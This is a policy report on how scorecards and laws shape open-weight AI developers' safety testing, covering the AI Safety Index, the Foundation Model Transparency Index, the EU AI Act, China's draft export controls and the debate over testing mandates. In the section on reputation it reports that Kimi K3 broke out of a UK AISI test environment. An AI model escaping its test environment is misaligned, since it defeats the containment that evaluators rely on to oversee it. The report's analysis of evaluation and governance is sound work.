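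Some of the criteria reflect the institute's own interests. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Neither depends on how thoroughly a developer tests its models.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

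*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford University and their colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for this third edition of the index.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored reports on 13 companies against a list of indicators. Seven companies, including Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports about their main models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and gave companies an opportunity to clarify their practices. A company gets no credit for information it keeps private, so a low score is not evidence about its undisclosed practices.

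A high score doesn't prove safety either. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the first edition's 100 indicators covered how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. Much of this has little to do with misuse. In 2025 ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

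Stanford University (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stanford had changed the indicators, so if the new ones were harder to meet, these figures overstate how much individual companies cut back.

The average also fell because the index added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The other nine companies averaged about 49, based on the scores in AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*.

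### SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and a Chinese scheme

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The ratings cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is responsible. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. A good rating shows that a company has written sound rules, but doesn't show whether the company follows them.

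AI Lab Watch is a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that examines what leading companies do to prevent catastrophes. He last updated it in September 2025, so it does not cover the open-weight releases of 2026.

These scorecards share some evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own experts decided the grades. It also drew on AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. If all three reach similar conclusions about a company, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate investigations.

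ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated research institute, invited Chinese companies to register for tests of their models in June and July 2026. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Testing the models themselves avoids relying on a company's own documents, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

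### The grades and who is missing

The table gives the July 2026 safety grades and the December 2025 transparency scores. A dash means the index did not cover the company.

| Developer | Safety: overall | Safety: risk assessment | Safety: frameworks | Transparency, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | 35 |
| Google | C (2.01) | C+ | C | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | 31 |
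| Z.AI | D- (0.88) | F | D- | – |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- | 26 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | 18 |
| IBM | – | – | – | 95 |
| NVIDIA | – | – | – | – |

Neither index covers NVIDIA, Microsoft, Ai2, Moonshot, Tencent or Thinking Machines. NVIDIA's absence is a serious gap because Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the strongest US open-weight models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists NVIDIA and Microsoft among twelve developers with published frameworks, so a lack of documents does not explain NVIDIA's absence.

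The grades for OpenAI, Google and Meta reflect little of how these companies handle open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute assesses risk testing on each company's current flagship, which for these three were the hosted models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. OpenAI therefore gets little or no credit for testing gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning, and Google loses little for publishing no weapons or hacking test results for Gemma 4. The transparency index likewise scored OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5, but it scored Meta on the open-weight Llama 4.

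The two indices mostly rank companies in the same order. Both scored eight companies, but AIgazine does not list xAI's transparency score. For the other seven, including Anthropic, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The sample is small, and some agreement is unsurprising because the safety index also grades information sharing. DeepSeek's ranks differ most, at fourth of the seven for transparency and sixth for safety.

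### DeepSeek on both scorecards

DeepSeek's transparency score of 32 was one point above Meta's and three below OpenAI's. The Stanford researchers wrote the report on R1 themselves, so DeepSeek's score was based on what it had already made public. A developer can earn many of these points by explaining how it built a model, even if it never tests whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

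For the risk assessment part of the safety index, the experts looked for dangerous-capability tests of DeepSeek's V4 and found none. They also found no safety framework. DeepSeek had signed China's domestic safety commitments, but one expert dismissed such promises as generic. The company did not answer the survey, so it added nothing to the public evidence.

DeepSeek received a D- in information sharing and in current harms, and an F in every other area. The grade for current harms depends partly on public safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the developer's help, so disclosing little hurts a company's grade less in this area. Z.AI and Alibaba also earned their best grades there, a C- each, above Meta's D-.

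The indices assessed different DeepSeek models about six months apart, so some of the gap may reflect a change in the company's reporting. But OpenAI and DeepSeek scored almost the same on transparency and 1.8 points apart on safety, and timing alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 came too late for the July index. If it had been in force and earned the same C- as Meta's framework, DeepSeek's overall score would have risen by at most 0.28 points, to about 0.75, which is just enough for a D-.

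IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency. According to AIgazine, it was the only company that gave outsiders access to its training datasets and enough detail to recreate how it prepared them. IBM deserves the score, but customers may mistake it for a safety rating, and the safety index does not include a grade for IBM that would correct this impression.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

For its October 2026 count, SemiAnalysis used a simpler measure and checked whether the developer had published a safety result for each particular model. It found results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases (3.6%). The firm counted different sizes and variants separately, so the percentage looks worse than the developers' record on their main models.

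The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a count of model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. Of the 857 releases, 741 were product models and 116 research models, according to Arab 48.

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested its model. It also did not apply a main model's result to that model's other sizes and versions.

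This rule can produce odd percentages. Suppose a developer publishes a safety report on its largest model and releases that model alongside five smaller sizes, each of the six in two versions. It has disclosed a result for one of its 12 releases, so its rate is 8%. A developer that publishes the same report but releases only one version of the large model scores 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore warned readers not to rank companies by their percentages.

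Developers' record is poor even under generous assumptions. If the 857 releases were about 86 models with ten variants each, and each of the 31 published results belonged to a different model, about 36% of models would have a published result. But only nine of those results were available at or before launch, so only about one model in ten would have had a published result when people could first use it. The second figure matters more because developers cannot recall open weights after releasing them.

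The standard for disclosure was also fairly low. Google's statement that Gemma 4 produced "minimal policy violations" might have met it, even though the statement included no scores.

Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that SemiAnalysis measured whether developers published test results, not whether they ran tests. DeepSeek, for example, states in a general document that it evaluates its models and attacks them in tests, but it gives no results with that statement. SemiAnalysis also provided no comparable figure for US developers, so the count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less. A fair comparison would have to include every size of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Granite.

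SemiAnalysis also found that, regardless of the number of variants, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public test results for all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. Tencent came closer in November, when it released Hy4 with results for hacking and biology.

### Whether openness helps or hurts a grade

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose flagship models are closed, received the highest grades on the safety index, while the companies best known for open weights received low grades. The top three also published far more about their safety testing, which is a simpler explanation for the gap than a penalty for openness.

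One indicator puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage. It measures whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards, and nobody has found a reliable way to do that once the weights are public. The disadvantage is fair because it reflects a real weakness of open-weight models. The indicator is one of nine for current harms, so it would account for only about 2% of the overall grade if the experts weighted all nine equally.

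The safety index is lenient towards open weights in a more important respect. It applies the same testing indicators to downloadable and hosted models, although a missing biological test should lower the score more when the developer publishes the weights.

Developers earn credit on the transparency index for some kinds of openness, such as IBM giving others access to its training data. But publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a good score. Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek and Meta, which have both published weights, as "quite opaque".

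### Did low grades change anyone's practice?

The early transparency indices give the clearest sign that a scorecard can affect disclosure. The highest score in 2023 was Llama 2's 54, and the average in 2024 was 58. Scores rose partly because the researchers began asking companies to report information instead of searching for it themselves, but the companies did disclose more when asked. The lower scores of 2025 suggest that the improvement did not last, though the new criteria make this uncertain.

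Changes in safety testing that followed a low grade are harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) criticised one of the three leading companies for running no uplift study in its latest round of tests. In July 2026, the institute found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model being assessed, though its evidence sheet lists early results from an outside laboratory study of Gemini, apparently done on the previous version.

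Meta is a more promising case because it rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. But it had other reasons to rewrite its rules, since legal deadlines in the US and EU were approaching and it had new leadership and a new flagship to launch. Its grade rose even though the experts criticised Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the July results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding, though this is clearer for the promises than for the testing.

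The Future of Life Institute lowered Z.AI's grade from a D to a D- in July 2026 and urged it to publish a full safety framework and move beyond "passive deference to regulation". The institute did not count the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI, perhaps because it appeared after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

By mid-August, Z.AI had announced a staged release for GLM-5.3 and a large investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) called these two of the most significant safety moves by a Chinese developer. Both announcements came within weeks after the low grade, but Z.AI attributed the staged release to the model's hacking ability.

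The institute also urged DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, and DeepSeek did so five months later, at least briefly. This is the closest match between a recommendation and a developer's action, but there is no direct evidence that the index prompted it. DeepSeek received an F in an earlier edition of the index, according to Stocktwits, then a D in December 2025 and another F in July 2026. The institute had added an expert and two indicators by then, so changes in the grading may explain some of the last drop.

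Companies can also ignore the graders. Reuters asked xAI about its low grade in December 2025 and received what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. xAI then did not answer the institute's next survey, the first it had missed since the index began.

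## Legal, commercial and political pressure on voluntary practice

A legal duty is binding, unlike the bad grade that xAI ignored. Meta tested Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 although no law required it to. Whether the law required testing for later releases depends on the date, the country and how much computing power went into training. Some tests that would have been voluntary in 2024 were compulsory by 2026.

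### European duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

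Every provider must document its model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

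Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, and it ends when a model poses systemic risk. The licence must also be open, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. GLM-5.3's licence sets a condition for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, which would probably disqualify the model for a similar reason.

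Leading open-weight models can cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice that threshold. Any developer that put one of these models on the European market after August 2025 probably had a legal duty to test it.

OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties began, but the company's hostile fine-tuning of the model was probably still voluntary. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At the chip's standard peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

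The EU AI Act pushes some developers toward testing and documentation. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to show how it meets European requirements. Developers can also respond by avoiding the EU market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives people and companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, and Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation when it held back an earlier multimodal model in 2024. Copies of the weights still circulate, so restricting the licence improves safety much less than testing the model does.

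### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way. A signatory with a systemic-risk model commits to testing it, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reporting to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It has to publish summaries of its reports only "as necessary", so a company could test thoroughly and publish little of the result.

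Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act, but have to demonstrate compliance another way.

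The Code also has a version of the ratchet problem. A signatory does not have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model, and the commitment to test still applies. But each stronger open release exempts more closed models from the security commitment.

### California's disclosure law

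California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and does not exempt open-weight models. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

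California's law does not specify which tests to run or which results should stop a release. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Meta's commitment to fine-tune a model for harm before publishing the weights is therefore enforceable in California if the model is large enough, but only until Meta changes that commitment.

SB 53 had little effect on Chinese developers. According to the estimates ChinaTalk cites, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had crossed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The White House's testing scheme excluded open models in August, so it gave their developers no new reason to test.

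### China's rules for public services

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not clearly cover a developer that posts weights on a foreign website.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes China's domestic rules as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. A company that runs a chatbot in China therefore has to test its model for forbidden content and train it to avoid such content. Webster notes that some of these political restrictions are built into the weights of Chinese models, so foreign users who download the models get them too. These rules push developers toward testing for content safety rather than for dangerous capabilities.

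The government also has less formal ways to influence releases. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials must not have seen those releases as an unacceptable risk. That conclusion assumes officials examined the models closely, which they may not have done. Their public signals were mixed. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for better measures against loss of control.

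### The draft export controls of 16 October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

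Companies would need a licence to export AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities, or the core technology of leading models, including their weights. As ChinaTalk reads the draft, a model counts as leading if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top 10 on public measures such as performance, use, training efficiency or safety.

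The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule for models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max exceed the size threshold. Tencent's Hy4 is much smaller, so it would probably need a top-10 ranking to be covered. Because the rankings include safety, a developer could bring its model under the controls by making it unusually safe.

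Although described as an "export ban", the draft would automatically license open-source releases and exempt technology already in the public domain. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final. In this respect the draft discourages testing, since a rushed release leaves less time for it.

One part, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's social-media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account did not name the models, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 could be one of them if the last four digits are a date. Registration did not prevent companies from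 publishing weights.

### What the order of events can prove

Several Chinese developers became more cautious in the weeks after the draft, but one had acted earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.AI holds back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing | 9 weeks before |
| 16 October | The ministries publish the draft, and registration begins | – |
| 24 October | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking material filtered out of its training | 8 days after |
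| 4 November | Tencent launches Hy4, also filtered | 19 days after |
| 15 November | Public comments on the draft close | 30 days after |
| 16 November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights | 31 days after |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its release policy, which is gone from its site a day later | 48 days after |

The published draft cannot have caused Z.AI's delay, though Z.AI may have expected some form of regulation. In the South China Morning Post on 8 July, Shen (2026) quoted the researcher Mark Witzke, who thought China might come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

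Moonshot almost certainly chose its filter before 16 October too, since it could hardly have trained both the 2.8-trillion-parameter model and its unfiltered comparison version in eight days. But Moonshot may have known about the draft in advance. The commerce ministry said in a statement, reproduced by IT之家, that the government consulted major companies before publishing the draft, but it did not name them.

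The same reasoning applies to Tencent and to the filtering of Qwen4-Max, since both Tencent and Alibaba had to change their training data. But Alibaba's decision to keep the weights private required no retraining, so the company could have made it at any time in the 31 days after the draft. DeepSeek had almost seven weeks, plenty of time to write a 12-page policy.

Even where the timing fits, it isn't enough to separate the effect of the draft from that of other events. CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers were using DeepSeek's model. According to Ding and Anderson, China's top economic planner said in early November that it was accelerating new safety standards for AI developers. Either could have encouraged the same caution.

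The proposed ban on malicious-code technology is a more plausible reason for filtering than the licensing rules. Because licences for open-source releases were automatic, a company had little reason to weaken its model to get permission to export it. But it might have feared that officials would treat a model good at writing attacks as banned technology. The developers have described their filters as a precaution against misuse, which is compatible with this explanation.

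### Competition for users

Competition for downloads discourages developers from running long tests. Webster explains that an open release can attract investors and talented staff, and that Qwen users may bring business to Chinese cloud services. Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, so they benefit when other companies host their models. Alibaba may have been responding to competitive pressure when it promised to release Qwen3.8-Max's weights days after Kimi K3's launch.

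Waiting also gives rivals a chance to release first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 on the day OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for the second time. How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how fast the field is moving. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts Moonshot's usual interval between major releases at six months, so two weeks of testing would take up about 8% of that time. But if Moonshot were only a month ahead of its nearest rival, the same two weeks would use up half its lead.

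Moonshot expects the time between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Two weeks of testing would then take up at most 4% of that time. Chip shortages could therefore make waiting easier, but they would also leave less computing power for testing models through hostile fine-tuning.

A rival's release can also reduce the benefit of a developer's restraint. An attacker deterred by Moonshot's filter could instead use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which scored higher than the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test.

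### Reputation and revenue

Incidents push developers toward testing. According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment but did not try to attack other companies' websites. Researchers said at the time that the model lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot announced its filtered successor about three months after K3's launch. This may have been a response to the criticism, but the timing doesn't prove it.

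Caution can also improve a developer's reputation. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, before GLM-5.3 no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a neutral observer. He also praised the delay when it began, before anyone could see what the extra testing achieved. Praise that early rewards a company for announcing a safety delay, whether or not it later publishes the results.

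Revenue from hosted access gives developers a reason to delay publishing weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, or never to publish them, as with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. A delay gives developers more time for testing but doesn't oblige them to test.

China's draft would strengthen this incentive because selling access through an app or an API would not count as exporting the model. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant at Ankura, says the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). More models will soon be large enough to fall under the controls. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, at least two and a half times the draft's limit. Keeping those models closed for commercial or legal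 reasons would reduce the risk from downloaded copies, even without additional safety testing.

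## The argument over mandates

Governments could stop relying on these mixed incentives and impose a mandate, a legal duty to test a model, delay it, disclose results or add safeguards before publishing the weights. People arguing about mandates often confuse three rules: a ban on open weights, a requirement that a model pass a safety test before release, and a requirement to test and report that leaves the release decision to the developer. Few people in the 2026 debate defended a ban, and even some opponents of restrictions would accept required testing.

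### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, press reports suggested that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Palantir published an open letter defending open weights, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported that 77 organisations had signed by the time Anthropic replied on 27 July. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed.

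Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open weights let many more people find and fix weaknesses. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

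The letter does not mention a duty to test, so a company could sign it and still support one. The long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that the industry opposes mandates. However, the phrase "premature restrictions" is vague enough to cover a rule that keeps a model private after a bad test result.

In Anthropic's reply, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

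Amodei disagreed with the signatories about whether wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense would take years. He wanted rigorous testing before release to answer such questions. But tests can show only how much a model helps an attacker, not how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

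Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company in its headline of wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good."

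A testing rule for all capable models would also cost Anthropic money, but less than it would cost a rival with no testing program, because Anthropic already tests its models extensively.

### The case against mandates

The full case against mandates has four premises, though few opponents rely on all of them:

1. Leading developers already test their models.
2. Their practice improves as the models become more capable.
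3. Open models have caused little serious harm.
4. A mandate would burden small developers or push users towards foreign models.

OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss supports the first premise, but it does not show that other developers are equally careful. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none. A developer could do useful tests and still fall short of this standard, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that adequate testing is already normal.

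The second premise is true of some companies. Meta now commits to testing altered weights. DeepSeek published V3.2 with no safety results but wrote a release policy a year later. But Google published less about dangerous capabilities for Gemma 4 than for the much weaker Gemma 2.

The third premise had more support in 2025 than it does now. That August, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". By October 2026, hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack more than 200 organisations, though it is unclear whether they ran a downloaded copy.

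Harm from open models is also difficult to count. CBS News notes that Anthropic's control of its hosted system helped reveal that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". If they had used a private copy of an open-weight model instead, its developer would probably have seen nothing. A low number of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

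Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, acknowledged in *Locked Down* that the most visible dangers so far had come from closed models inside the laboratories. He was tempted to cite this as a reason to spread AI widely, but thought doing so would be "dishonest rhetoric" because he expected serious misuse eventually.

Some academics oppose restrictions without claiming that AI is safe. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and a co-author, proposes making society more resilient instead. Kapoor also led the 2024 work on marginal risk. Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to extraordinary interventions: they restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal governance.

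Those objections apply more strongly to a ban than to a testing law. A law that Congress passed after public debate would not bypass normal governance, whereas the White House's unpublished framework is open to that criticism. The developer is also partly responsible, because it chose to publish the weights. The objection about anticipated harm is harder to answer, because pre-release testing is meant to allow action before anyone is hurt.

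On the fourth premise, AI Frontiers warns of a "regulatory cliff", where a developer suddenly faces uncertain legal duties once its model crosses an arbitrary size threshold. Closed developers can comply more easily because they control how people use their models. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also concludes that restricting access may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Exempting weak models would protect most small developers, but not a small company that builds a strong model.

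Users already have attractive alternatives abroad. In the year to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to figures the Manhattan Institute cites. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) claims in its subtitle that fear of open-source AI "Is Ceding Ground to China". But Chinese developers gained this lead while few American open-weight models faced a testing mandate, so mandates did not cause it. A future mandate would probably drive away few users if it required a two-week test, but could drive away many if it required an indefinite wait for approval.

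AI Frontiers argues against restricting releases but suggests that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing the model. It sees "few compelling public-interest objections" to that much transparency.

### The weakest-developer argument

Supporters of mandates can reply that an attacker can choose the most useful open model available, so the least careful developer with a capable model can set the level of risk for everyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes the related complaint that each developer decides what to release by its own judgment, without shared standards.

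In a hypothetical example, ten developers build equally capable models, each with a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. Nine test for the ability and keep the weights private if they find it, while the tenth publishes without testing. Each test succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one dangerous model reaches the public depends on how good the tests are and whether the models tend to share the same dangers.

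| Who tests | Separate dangers, tests catch 80% | Separate dangers, tests catch 99% | Shared danger, tests catch 80% | Shared danger, tests catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 65% | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| Nine of ten | 25% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| All ten | 18% | 1% | 9% | 1% |

"Separate dangers" means that knowing one model has the ability doesn't help predict whether the others do. In that case, voluntary testing by nine developers cuts the risk from 65% to 25%, even with mediocre tests. Opponents of mandates are right to count that as a benefit.

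"Shared danger" means that either all ten models have the ability or none does, perhaps because it appears once a model is capable enough. The nine careful developers then achieve nothing by keeping their weights private, because attackers can download the tenth model. Biology may be close to this case. As Zhang points out, other leading open-weight models performed comparably to gpt-oss on practical knowledge and troubleshooting.

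Even a mandate that reached the tenth developer would barely help if all ten models shared the same danger and each developer's tests had only an 80% chance of catching it. A single miss would be enough to release it to the public. If the tests caught it 99% of the time, the mandate would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. A government evaluator that examined every model could also help by telling the other developers when it found a danger in one of them.

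Supporters add that a developer can drop a voluntary promise. OpenAI and Meta rewrote their release rules, and DeepSeek's policy was gone from its website a day after publication. A law is harder to change, although a legislature can weaken it or a regulator can decline to enforce it.

Unpublished test results are another concern. After Llama 3.1 was released, the Center for AI Policy asked Congress for minimum standards so that gaps in Meta's testing would "not continue to be overlooked". A rule requiring developers to disclose their results could address this concern without giving officials power over releases.

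The final premise is that a single irreversible release may cause severe harm. If so, waiting for "demonstrated harms", as the July signatories recommend, could mean acting too late. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would instead put the burden of proof on developers, basing release decisions on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". Since tests cannot prove that a model is safe, a workable law would have to specify how much evidence is enough and who bears the remaining risk.

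### Whether a mandate would reach the careless developer

A law would not necessarily close the gap left by uneven voluntary practice. If nine of ten developers already test their models and the tenth is outside the law's reach, a mandate only requires the nine to do what they already do, and the risk stays the same unless the law also improves their tests.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, tries to answer this objection in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He agrees that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but argues that "it does not follow that they should be exempt" from safety rules. He wants Congress to require testing and ban models that fail. The government could enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

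Such a ban would keep most businesses away from a dangerous model and could make a very large one inconvenient to run. It would be much less effective against a determined attacker who had already copied the weights or could use a foreign cloud service. Copies of WizardLM-2 spread even though Microsoft withdrew it within hours.

MacCarthy compares this with gun laws, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison holds for small-scale harms that many people could each cause, but it is weaker for a pandemic, which one successful attacker could start.

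MacCarthy answers the objection that attackers can strip an open model's safeguards by arguing that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. But developers of closed models can still cut off access, so a better answer would be to require tests on altered weights.

MacCarthy would require foreign developers to comply with US safety rules before they could sell to the US market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes much the same for all models, including Chinese open-weight ones. Companies that want American customers would then have a reason to submit to testing. But Amodei's argument against banning American businesses from using Chinese models, that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", also applies here. Conditions on market access are therefore useful mainly for influencing developers before release.

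Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. MacCarthy points to existing US–Chinese cooperation against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. These precedents are encouraging, but a shared testing regime would require each government to trust evaluations of technology that both consider strategically important.

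A mandate could also be weak at home. *Check Before Launch*, from the US think tank Third Way, calls for an independent review before every frontier launch to determine whether the model is safe to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the mandate's strength would depend on CAISI's limited staff and budget.

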